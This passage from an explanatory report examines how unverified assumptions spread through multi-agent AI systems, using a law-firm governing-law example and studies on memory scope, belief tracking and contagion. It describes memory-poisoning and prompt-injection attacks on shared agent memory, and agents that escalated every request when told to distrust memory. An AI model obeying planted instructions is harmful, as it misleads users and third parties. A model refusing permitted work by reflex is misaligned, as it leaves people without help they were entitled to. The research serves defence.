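When instructed to distrust the memory, the agents granted no requests wrongly, but they escalated every request, even when the memory was right. The instruction was to escalate if the decision depended on the clearance, and it always did. A research agent under a similar instruction would return every stored governing law to a lawyer, which is safe but makes the memory pointless.

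Three of the models made correct decisions again when Kwon gave them a second source, a staff directory with Alice's true clearance. They made no wrong grants in 30 requests and escalated none, and they still granted legitimate requests when the directory and the memory agreed. The directory helped even when the false memory had no warning attached. Kwon concludes that no consequential decision should rest on a single memory.

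However, the directory was always correct, and the agents' instructions called it authoritative and told them to check it. In the client's case, the signed contract could serve the same purpose. A second summary of the client's email would not help, because it would contain no new information about the governing law.

These results all come from constructed scenarios, often with only 10 to 15 items per condition, and most of the models were no longer the strongest available in 2026. Kwon ran the models at temperature zero, a setting that removes most random variation from their output, so the percentages are exact counts for these scenarios, not estimates for real offices. In a partial repeat with three models at temperature 0.7, flat claims were still much more dangerous than hedged ones. But after a "probably"-type hedge, Sonnet granted 27% of the requests above Alice's level, up from none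 at temperature zero. In ordinary use, models may therefore grant such requests after hedged claims more often than they did in the main tests.

### Telling a fact from someone's belief

Keeping the words "the client believes" in a handoff is useful only if the next model treats the claim as the client's belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. One type of question has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, even when p is false.

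*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief of this kind than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. They did better with other people's beliefs, as in "Mary believes that p", where accuracy fell by 1.6% in the newer models and 15.5% in the older ones. Handoffs usually describe a client in the third person, so the third-person results are more relevant.

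The error is also almost the reverse of dropping "probably". The models could recognise the study's false statements as false, and they let the facts override the belief. When a model hasn't seen a contract, it has no fact to replace the belief with and may accept the belief as fact. Kwon's "a user thinks" version is closer to this situation. It led to no wrong grants in access control, but in the budget task GPT-4o-mini and Llama approved as many excessive expenses as they did with a flat figure.

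Suzgun and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025 or before. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You*, repeated the belief question with ten open models, some from 2026, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The weakness was still there, but its size depended on the phrase. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I believe" and 50 points lower after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt".

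Much of the weakness came from misreading the task. The models could report a belief accurately but often judged whether it was true instead. When their written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, they answered correctly for only 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when it did not. Averaged over four common phrases such as "I think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with neither instruction, 80.7% when the models were told not to check the facts, and 37.2% when they were told to check them. An agent whose job is to check facts may be especially prone to this mistake, so a firm could have it record what the client believes before it checks whether the client is right.

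Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers some of them using a different test, with questions about what people believe and who has access to which information. On its strictest score, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for humans. Given this large improvement in a related skill, the 34.3% from the earlier study is probably too high for current closed models, but neither test measures by how much.

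## Where a statement holds, and how its scope is widened

A checked statement can still mislead an agent that applies it to the wrong case. Suppose the company in the example also has a maintenance contract, which is governed by English law. "English law governs" is true of that contract but not of the supply contract. An agent might read the maintenance contract, copy its clause correctly and save "client: English law". The agent has not guessed or dropped a hedge, but the next agent that works on the supply contract will find this entry and apply the six-year limit.

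### Truth in a context

In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), the computer scientist John McCarthy made a statement's context explicit by writing $ist(c, p)$, which means that the proposition $p$ is true in the context $c$. In one of his examples, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Context here means the circumstances in which a statement holds, not the text that a model receives.

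If $p$ is "English law governs", the company's two contracts give

$$ist(\text{maintenance contract},\, p) \quad\text{and}\quad ist(\text{supply contract},\, \neg p).$$

A statement $p$ can be true in one context while $\neg p$ is true in another. Without their contexts, the two statements contradict each other. If the store contains only $p$, a later agent won't see the contradiction that could have revealed the missing context.

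Nothing about the supply contract follows from the first formula alone. To carry $p$ across, an agent needs a further premise that connects the two contexts, a step McCarthy called lifting. For example, the company may have signed a framework agreement $f$ whose governing-law clause covers every order placed under it. For any order $c$ without a clause of its own, the rule is

$$ist(f, p) \wedge under(c, f) \rightarrow ist(c, p).$$

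With this rule, the agent can check whether the order was part of the framework. An agent that reuses "English law" without any rule acts as if that condition were always met. It may be right, but a later agent has no condition to test.

The same reasoning applies to conclusions. "The claim is in time" depends on the governing law and the date of the breach, so an agent can rely on it only where both premises hold. If $S(x)$ is the set of cases for which somebody has established $x$, a conclusion from $p_1$ and $p_2$ is safe to use only within $S(p_1) \cap S(p_2)$, which is no larger than either set.

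A statement can also include the condition under which it holds. "If English law governs a simple contract, the time limit is six years" is true for every client of the firm, subject to the usual exceptions. Without the "if" clause, the statement is true only for some of the clients' contracts.

### Three ways to widen a statement

| Error | What the agent had grounds for | What it stored | Missing field |
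|---|---|---|---|
| From contract to client | English law governs the maintenance contract | "client: English law" | Matter |
| From client to all clients | English law governed ten recent clients' contracts | "contracts: English law" | Client |
| From this task to later tasks | English law is a fair assumption for a fee estimate | "supply contract: English law" | Task and period |

The firm's memory already contains the first error. The second is likely when an agent condenses that memory. Given ten entries that name different clients and the same law, the agent can save space by merging them into one line, and the clients' names are the obvious thing to cut.

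The third error can occur even when a statement is applied to the right client and contract. Suppose a partner wants a quick fee estimate for the supply dispute and tells the system to assume English law. This is reasonable because the fee would be much the same under Scots law. But if the file records the assumption without the task it was made for, another agent may later use it to calculate the deadline for suing. The file should also record the period the statement covers, since the parties could amend the clause.

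In all three cases, later agents treat a blank field as if it meant "all".

### Keys, and a rule for changing them

The direct remedy is to file each record under a client, a matter, a task and a period, and to return it only when all four match the case at hand. For the maintenance contract, the record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | English law governs |
| Client | The company |
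| Matter | Maintenance contract |
| Task | All tasks on this matter |
| Period | From signature until any amendment |

If a record's scope is left blank, it should count as "unknown" and produce no match. To make a record apply generally, an agent then has to write "all", which another agent or a lawyer can question. The record also needs a source and a date for rechecking, but neither would stop an agent from applying it to the wrong contract.

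Keys protect a record only while they stay attached to it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, propose a rule for this. They would give each stored item seven fields besides its content, one of which is its scope: the users, tools, times and groups for which an agent may use it. Most memory systems, they observe, explicitly represent only the content. Their rule, which they call scope non-expansion, is that an operation may keep or narrow an item's scope but never silently widen it. If $r$ is the old record and $r'$ the new one,

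$$S(r') \subseteq S(r).$$

The rule covers every operation on a record, including writes to shared memory. It matters most when an agent reorganises the store or retrieves from it. An agent that merges ten clients' entries into "contracts: English law" breaks the rule, because the new entry covers clients that none of the ten mentioned. An agent also breaks it by retrieving one client's record to answer another client's question.

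The word "silently" still allows scope to be widened openly. For example, a lawyer who has read the framework agreement could extend "English law" to the orders under it and record why. But Ding and colleagues found little in the literature on how to do this. Systems that enforce scope tend to have categories fixed at design time and no procedure for moving an item from one scope to another.

There is also little evidence on how often systems break the rule. The usual memory benchmarks test whether a system returns the right content, so it can pass by returning a correct fact from outside the requester's scope. Scope non-expansion is a proposal based on a reading of the literature, and nobody has yet shown how much error it would prevent in an office.

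### SAFE-Mem: limits on who can establish what

Scope can also depend on who made a statement. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that gives every stored claim three labels to stop an agent from treating something it read on a web page as its user's decision.

A claim's *kind* is what it would bind if the agent adopted it. The five kinds, from weakest to strongest, are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. For example, "The supplier's letter mentions English law" is a description, "English law governs the contract" is an attribute, and "always use English law" is a rule. A claim's *authority* is the strongest kind its source can establish. The person the agent serves can establish any kind, another party to a conversation can establish attributes, and an outside document can establish only descriptions. A claim's *scope* is the party over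 whom that authority holds.

A claim $c$ with kind $\kappa(c)$ and authority $\alpha(c)$ counts at the lower of the two:

$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c)).$$

If an attachment from the supplier reads "you may treat English law as agreed", the sentence is worded as a permission but has only the authority of a description. The agent may report that the supplier wrote it but may not rely on it.

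When a request $q$ arrives, a language model decides which kind of claim the answer needs, $u(q)$, and which party it is about, $t(q)$. The system admits a stored claim only if

$$\lambda(c) \ge u(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(u(q) = \text{description} \;\text{ or }\; t(q) \in s(c)\big),$$

where $s(c)$ is the claim's scope. One client's statement about its own contracts therefore cannot settle a question about another client. This protection depends on the first step, because the scope condition does not apply to requests for descriptions. In a check against human labels, the model separated descriptions from the other kinds for 94.0% of requests with GPT-5.6-terra and 85.3% with GPT-4o-mini.

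Li and colleagues tested the scope label with EHRAgent, a system that answers questions about patient records using a memory shared by several users. One user attacked the system by storing reasoning that directed other users' questions to the wrong patient's records.

| Defence | Executed code that targeted the wrong patient | Memories lost to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.0% |
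| Separate memory for each user | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| SAFE-Mem | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem without the scope check | 44.4% | 2.0% |

The scope check is what kept code for the wrong patient from running, but the agent still drafted such code on 72.4% of the questions. In a law firm the draft is often the product, so a check that covered only tool calls would not stop a wrong letter. The test was also small, since the percentages fit a set of only about 30 questions. The agent drafted wrong code less often without the scope check, which suggests a good deal of noise.

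A larger test used 2,999 attacks hidden in web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs. SAFE-Mem reduced the share that succeeded from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent also recalled 86.3% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, up from 75.9%. Another defence, which withheld everything derived from outside content, stopped about as many attacks on that model, but recall was only 9.6%.

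These attacks all borrowed authority that their source lacked. The intake agent's assumption has a different defect, and SAFE-Mem might strengthen that assumption. Under its rules, an agent's output inherits the lowest authority among the texts the agent was working from. If the system treats the client as its user, and the intake agent has only the client's email, then "English law governs" inherits the client's full authority, although the client never wrote it. Li and colleagues state that the system does not cover false facts that borrow no authority, and that a user's own mistake keeps the user's authority.

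### MemCo: evidence for wider use

Some of what an agent learns should reach the others. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a local memory for its own environment and lets tested patterns move into a global memory that all agents read. Its agents worked on puzzles such as household tasks in a text-based simulation. A kettle's location, for example, stays in local memory, but the procedure "fill it, then heat it" can move to the global one.

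Before sharing a record, the system replaces specific objects with roles where it can, so "kettle 1" becomes "target object". It keeps the conditions under which the procedure applies, the order of the actions and the outcome. It then pools the evidence for records that match exactly in all these respects. Each run of a task contributes at most one vote for or against a given local record, so an agent can't strengthen a pattern by repeating it within one run.

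The share of votes in favour is a poor guide when there are few votes, since one success out of one is 100%. Liao and colleagues therefore use the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true success rate. For $s$ votes of which a share $\rho$ are in favour, it is

$$W = \frac{s\rho + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{s\rho(1-\rho) + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{s + z^2},$$

where $z$ sets the level of confidence. With nine successes in ten and $z = 1.96$, the value for an ordinary 95% interval, the lower bound is about 60%. MemCo needs only a lower limit, so it uses the one-sided value $z = 1.645$, which gives about 65%. With 90 successes in 100, the one-sided bound rises to 84%.

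MemCo promotes a pattern when $W$ is at least 0.35 and the record is complete and informative enough. This is a low threshold, since six successes in ten pass, as do two in two, for which $W$ is about 0.43, although a single success does not. It also removes a pattern from global memory if later evidence lowers its $W$ below the threshold.

The bound is valid only if the votes are independent, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge they have not established. In a law firm, ten files that all copied "English law" from one memory entry would count as ten votes but contain only one observation. A firm also gets less feedback than a simulation. The simulated household shows at once whether an action worked, but a wrong time limit in a legal file may cause no visible trouble for years. A file that closed without complaint is therefore not a success in MemCo's sense.

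### A pattern is not a fact about one client

Suppose nine of the firm's last ten contract disputes were under English law. Those files are evidence of how often that happens, but they don't show which law governs the supply contract. That depends on a clause the ten earlier clients had no part in writing.

More files would not solve this, because as their number grows, the Wilson bound approaches the true proportion, not 100%. After ten thousand disputes, the firm might be almost certain that 90% are under English law, but if it assumed English law every time, it would still be wrong about one new client in ten.

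The proportion helps the agent decide whether to check. In the earlier calculation, a short question was worth asking whenever the chance of error was above about 3%, so at 10% the agent should still ask. If the pattern held in 99 cases out of 100, the question would not be worth asking unless the client could lose the whole claim.

A procedure is a better candidate for sharing. "Read the governing-law clause before choosing a limitation statute" can succeed or fail in each new case, regardless of which law the clause names. Nine successes in ten cases are evidence for the procedure because it is meant to apply to cases in general.

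### Does narrow scope waste knowledge?

A firm that files everything by client and matter will make its agents reread documents and rediscover what other agents already know. The experiments show that this burden can be large. In the patient-record test, giving each user a separate memory removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved.

MemCo's household tests support the same conclusion. With the open model Qwen3-32B, agents that used only their local memory succeeded on 96.4% of tasks in familiar room layouts but 89.6% in new ones. Agents that used only the global memory succeeded on 96.1% in familiar layouts and 97.1% in new ones. With both memories, the rates were 97.4% and 97.9%.

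But sharing more records can also lower success. When the system put five local and five global records into every prompt, success fell to 86.7% in familiar layouts and 81.8% in new ones, lower than with either memory alone. The full system first discarded records that didn't fit the current state of the task, and supplied fewer than two on average.

In the main comparison, which repeated each test three times, MemCo had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. In new layouts with Qwen3-32B, it reached 97.5%, compared with 79.7% without stored memory and 87.2% for G-Memory, an earlier shared-memory system. The evidence that the Wilson threshold improves accuracy is weaker. Replacing it with the plain success rate enlarged the global memory from 426 to 736 records and lowered success by 2.3 points in familiar layouts and 1.4 in new ones. These differences amount to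 seven runs out of 308 and four out of 280, come from a single set of memories, and are about as large as the normal variation between repeated runs. Thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50 gave nearly the same accuracy. The threshold clearly keeps the memory smaller, but it may not improve accuracy much.

None of these tasks resembles legal work, and the evaluation did not measure what happens when a local fact becomes global by mistake. Still, the tasks suggest a division that answers most of the objection, in which agents share procedures and conditional statements widely but keep facts about a particular contract with that contract. The agents then repeat only the reading of the clause, which takes minutes.

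A firm could also show an out-of-scope record as a lead, such as "another contract of this client is under English law; this one not checked". This carries some risk. When Li and colleagues showed inadmissible claims instead of withholding them, with a label restricting them to description, successful attacks rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on questions about long conversations improved by about three points. A stronger model can make better use of leads, but a firm should not depend on the label alone.

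### One client with two governing laws

Now suppose that the store contains only a correct record that English law governs the maintenance contract, and the company asks about the supply contract. If records are keyed by client and matter, the search returns nothing. The research agent then has to open the supply contract, where it finds the Scottish clause and learns that the claim has probably expired.

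This works only if the agent knows which contract the question is about. If the company writes "our contract", the agent's choice of contract becomes a new assumption. The search should therefore report that the client has two contracts, since even the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' reservation test missed a second match when the search did not show it.

The scope non-expansion rule would stop an agent from later rewriting the maintenance record as "client: English law". It would not catch an agent that wrote the broad version in the first entry, because the rule compares each record with the previous one. The form therefore has to require the agent to specify a matter when it writes the first entry.

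SAFE-Mem's scope label does not distinguish between the contracts, because both belong to the same party. If the client has told the system that "our contracts are under English law", the system can use that claim to decide a question about the supply contract. It checks the claims it retrieves for contradictions, but finds none if only "English law" is in memory. If it had also stored "Scots law" as the company's governing law, with equal authority, it would mark both claims as contested and the agent would report the disagreement.

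The result of MemCo's method depends on how the system turns a record into a general pattern. If the system keeps "maintenance contract" as a condition, the pattern will not apply to the supply contract. If it replaces that condition with the role "client's contract", two such files under English law are enough to pass the threshold, and the system makes the first two errors in the table in one step.

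The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the firm first reads the supply contract and saves "client: Scots law", and the company then asks about a breach of the maintenance contract that happened five and a half years ago. The agents would apply the five-year limit and report that the claim no longer exists, when the company has six months left to sue. The company would probably drop the claim, and nobody would have a reason to look at the contract again.

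## How other agents take up an assumption

A statement in a handoff or a memory store changes nothing until another agent uses it. That agent may repeat the statement, or it may rely on the statement without mentioning it, which is much harder to detect.

### Adoption without repetition

*From Spark to Fire* counts a statement as adopted by an agent in two cases. In direct entailment, the statement follows logically from what the agent wrote. In implicit reliance, the agent's conclusion would fail if the statement were removed from the context or negated. For example, the conclusion "The claim is in time" implicitly relies on the assumption that English law applies, because it would be false under Scots law.

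A designer who searches the agents' messages for "English law" will therefore get some cases wrong:

| What an agent writes | Contains "English law"? | Adopts it? |
|---|---|---|
| "English law governs, so the limit is six years" | Yes | Yes |
| "You have six months left to sue" | No | Yes |
| "The summary says English law, but nobody has checked the contract" | Yes | No |

The client receives the second message. A search for paraphrases would miss it too, since it does not mention governing law at all. To detect the reliance, the designer has to change the premise and see whether the answer changes. An agent's answers vary between runs even when the premise stays the same, so the designer has to run each version several times.

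### A model of spread

*From Spark to Fire* adapts a model of contagion to predict how far a claim will spread. In its communication graph $A$, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise. The probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim in round $t$ is $s_i(t)$. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the probability that one adopting agent's message causes a reader to adopt the claim in the next round. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the probability that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking it.

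Agent $j$ passes the claim to agent $i$ with probability $\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)$ and fails to do so with probability $1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms. The probability that at least one succeeds is then

$$f_i(t) = 1-\prod_j \big(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\big).$$

An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and kept it, or if it did not hold it and now adopts it:

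$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)f_i(t).$$

While few agents hold the claim, $1-s_i(t)$ is close to 1, and the chance that two messages both succeed is too small to matter. The equation then simplifies to

$$s_i(t+1) \approx (1-\delta)s_i(t) + \beta\sum_j a_{ij}s_j(t).$$

For all agents together, each round multiplies the list of probabilities by the matrix $(1-\delta)I+\beta A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Over many rounds, the growth depends on the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. The growth factor per round is $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$, so a claim spreads when

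$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Suppose four agents all read one another, and each has the same small probability of holding the claim. Each agent reads three others, so $\rho(A)=3$. If $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the growth factor is $0.8+0.3=1.1$, and the probability doubles in a little over seven rounds. If $\delta$ is 0.4 instead, the factor is $0.6+0.3=0.9$, and the claim fades.

A claim can spread without the whole group adopting it. In the first case, the full equation levels off when each agent has about a 31% chance of holding the claim. *From Spark to Fire* uses the term *false consensus* only when coverage, the average of the agents' probabilities, stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds. If the threshold were one half, this claim's coverage would always stay below it.

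In the model, a clearer warning in the handoff would lower $\beta$, and access to the signed contract would raise $\delta$. But the model also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful in an office. If three agents copied the same intake summary, then under the model a fourth agent has three separate chances to adopt the claim, even though all three messages repeat one guess.

### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

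The law firm's three agents form a one-way chain, in which no agent reads the work of a later one. All the eigenvalues of the chain's matrix $A$ are therefore zero, so $\rho(A)=0$ and the growth condition fails however large $\beta$ is.

The assumption can still easily reach the client. With $\beta=0.9$, the chance that it survives both handoffs at the first attempt is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the full equation gives an expected 1.7 adopting agents after one round and 2.2 after two, up from one at the start. The assumption eventually dies out because no message returns it to the intake agent, but this happens after the firm has sent its letter.

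Designers can therefore use the growth condition to predict whether a claim will keep circulating in a system with loops, but not whether it will reach the end of a pipeline that runs once.

The experiments in *From Spark to Fire* include the same problem. The paper tested five agents in several arrangements, with 20 trials of five rounds for each. In the chain, each agent read only the one before it. The table shows three of the arrangements, with $\rho(A)$ calculated from the links.

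| Arrangement | $\rho(A)$ | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Star: a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

For the chain, $\beta\rho(A)$ is zero and $\delta$ is 0.005, so the condition predicts decline. Yet the claim reached 92% coverage. The paper describes its risk measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

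These trials are also weak evidence about adoption. The planted "claim" was a random codeword, and the researchers counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. This measures repetition, which their definition distinguishes from adoption. A meaningless codeword also gives agents nothing to correct, which may be why $\delta$ was so close to zero.

The model fits the data well, but the fit did not test whether the model can predict how a claim spreads from a single agent, because every agent in the fitted model started at the average coverage observed after the first round. The fitted $\beta$ also varied from 0.37 to 0.92 across the arrangements. If it measured only how readily an agent accepts a claim, it should have been similar in all of them. A firm therefore can't assume that a $\beta$ measured in one system will hold in another.

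### Six frameworks and one outdated notice

A more realistic test used six software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's move in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. Each team had three or four agents, and some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

In five frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, average coverage was 89.2%. Reviewers did not reliably stop the spread. In the LangChain pipeline, for example, the reviewer received only earlier agents' output, so it had no independent source to check the notice against. A fourth agent that reviewed the drafting agent's letter without access to the client's contract would have the same limitation.

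These rates probably overstate how often agents would take up an ordinary guess. An agent has good reason to follow its standing instructions, so the notice is more like the partner's order to treat every enquiry as a matter of English law than like the intake agent's guess, which has no such authority.

In the two frameworks with a coordinator, LangGraph and CrewAI, a claim planted with the coordinator reached every agent. When the researchers planted it with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An orchestrator that writes "English law" into every brief can therefore do far more damage than one worker that assumes it in a single note. Part of the difference may arise because the LangGraph coordinator chooses which worker acts next, and a worker it never calls on cannot pass anything on.

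The researchers also measured how much erroneous material had built up before a correction arrived. Corrections at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, and corrections at step 6 came after an average of 3.9. These counts roughly indicate how much work the agents would have to redo, but they don't show that late corrections are less likely to succeed.

### When later agents correct errors

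Agents also repair each other's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten encyclopedia-like topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split the answers into single claims and compared them with reference facts, partly using a language model. They then gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

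In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual claims when the next agent rewrote the answer:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Kept although unsupported | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
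| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct, but then distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

More than half the claims were corrected or weakened, and only 7.3% became worse. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. Deletion helps explain how the hallucination score and factual accuracy could both fall. An agent that removes a doubtful sentence lowers the hallucination score without adding a correct sentence, and it may also remove correct details.

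Some of the improvement may also come from the choice of models. The reported averages match a fixed order in which GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the score could have fallen only because the later models were more careful. In a separate comparison that varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, which is better than the 0.418 it averaged when it wrote first. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271. Both the model and its position in the chain therefore seem to matter, although Jamshidi and colleagues do not state how many runs each order had. They also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but report no results for them.

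*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, by the same first author, reports the opposite trend. Six agents answered 1,317 questions and read one another's answers over five rounds. Without a defence, the amplification factor was 1.34, compared with 0.64 in the three-agent chains; values above 1 mean that hallucination grows. A group that keeps exchanging answers can return a false claim to agents that had dropped it, as in the contagion model, while a chain passes it on only once. But the questions, models and scoring also differed, so repeated exchange may not be the cause.

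The corrections in *Hallucination Cascade* probably depended on the later agents' existing knowledge. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it, but the drafting agent has no such knowledge of this client's contract.

### One misinformed agent among honest ones

The study closest to the client's case had no deceptive agents. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in each group of three a false passage as extra information, without warning them that it might be wrong. The groups then debated questions of common sense, morality and general knowledge for up to five turns. All the agents in a group used the same model, either Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

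When an agent working alone was given a relevant false passage, its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered accuracy by at most six points, so the falsehood, rather than the extra text, caused most of the loss.

To find out what the debate contributed, Becker and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over three separate answers from the same model. The same number of agents read the false passage in both conditions. With one misinformed agent in three, debate was never significantly better than the separate answers. When the debate also ended in a vote, it was 7 to 12 points worse on the moral questions for all three models. The other two agents outvoted the misinformed one when they answered separately, but in the debate it had a chance to persuade them first.

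When two or all three agents were misinformed, debate often raised scores compared with separate answers, by up to 24 points when the debate ended in a vote and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer decided. But Llama gained on only some tasks and did worse in debate on the common-sense questions. Even after debate, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

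Becker and colleagues examined the cases in which an uninformed agent disagreed with a colleague, and counted how often it held the colleague's answer one turn later. It was no more likely to switch to a misinformed colleague's answer than to an uninformed colleague's. But misinformed agents disagreed with the others far more often, so they had more opportunities to change another agent's answer. Others also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

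True information spread too. On the common-sense questions, giving one of the three agents a correct and relevant passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving false passages to all three. This difference was smaller on the general-knowledge questions and disappeared for GLM. A firm may therefore gain a lot by letting one agent read the contract, provided that the agent tells the others what it found.

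A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be wrong also helped. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the debate ended in a vote. It caused no clear loss when the passage was true. Unlike the drafting agent, these agents could compare what they read with their own knowledge. Asking another agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the others had already settled on their answers.

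Becker and colleagues ran the debates only with passages that two other language models had judged to support a wrong answer. On the common-sense and moral questions, those passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as passages that failed this check, so an average false note would probably do less harm than the passages used in the debates.

### Screening messages between agents

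*From Spark to Fire* also tests a program that intercepts each message before the next agent reads it. The program splits the message into individual claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it with the evidence for the sending agent to rewrite.

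The remaining claims are uncertain, and the program can handle them in three ways. In Speed mode, it tags them and sends them on unchecked. In Balanced mode, it checks those from influential agents, such as the ones that summarise or decide. In Strict mode, it checks all of them, using a knowledge base and a language model.

The researchers planted false claims in three of the frameworks and ran 1,080 trials per mode. The table compares the modes with a simpler defence, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. The number of tokens largely determines the price.

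| Defence | Final product free of the planted claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens per such product | Seconds per such product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Moving from Speed to Strict almost triples the tokens used and prevents final spread in five more runs out of 100. Results varied considerably around Speed's 89% average. With LangGraph and one wording of the planted claim, Speed kept only 58.3% of final products clean. The average also includes runs with a plain wording that rarely succeeded even without a defence. Without those runs, the three modes would average about 86%, 90% and 93%.

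The defence program had little effect unless it could block bad claims. When it could identify them but not stop them, 3.1% of final products were free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% when there was no defence. This version also used more tokens than the versions that lacked the other components.

Screening may slow a claim without eliminating it. In LangGraph, Strict mode reduced final coverage from 80% to 4%, and the fitted $\beta$ fell from 0.42 to 0.04. But the fitted $\delta$ also fell, from 0.08 to zero, so $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$. By the model's condition, the claim was still spreading, but the task ended before it got far. A longer task might therefore need a further check.

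The program would be less effective against the intake agent's assumption, because nothing in the law firm's file contradicts "English law governs". The test tasks told agents which data or tools to use, so a false claim about another source could contradict something on record. In Speed mode, the program would tag the statement as uncertain and send it on. In Strict mode, it would look for evidence, but without access to the contract it would find none and would also send the statement on with a tag. Several models in Kwon's tests ignored such tags.

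The research agent's statement that English law allows six years would pass the check because it is true. "The claim is in time" is harder to assess because it omits the premise it depends on. The program could confirm every legal rule in the file without establishing whether those rules apply to the contract.

### What planted falsehoods can show about agents' own guesses

Researchers plant falsehoods so that they can control how a claim is worded, where it starts and whether it is true. An assumption that an agent makes on its own may appear in one run and not in the next, and researchers have to find it before they can trace how it spreads.

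For the steps after the first handoff, a planted statement can be a fair substitute for an assumption an agent made itself, because the research agent responds the same way on average to identical text, whoever wrote it. The rest of the context must also match. An outdated notice in an agent's standing instructions has more authority than a line in a colleague's summary, and a passage chosen because it is misleading is more dangerous than an average guess.

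Planting assumptions can't show how often agents make them, since the researcher supplies every one. It also provides little evidence of how often an assumption is right. A system that rejected everything it couldn't confirm would resist every planted falsehood, but it would also reject true statements. Becker and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing true passages.

The greatest difference from the contagion model, in which an agent can adopt a claim only from another agent, is that agents may make the same guess independently. In Wang and Suresh's jurisdiction audit, models often supplied US rules although no other agent had suggested them. If the research agent runs on the same model as the intake agent, it may assume that English law applies even if that isn't in the summary. An experiment that counts every agent holding the assumption would then overstate the handoff's contribution.

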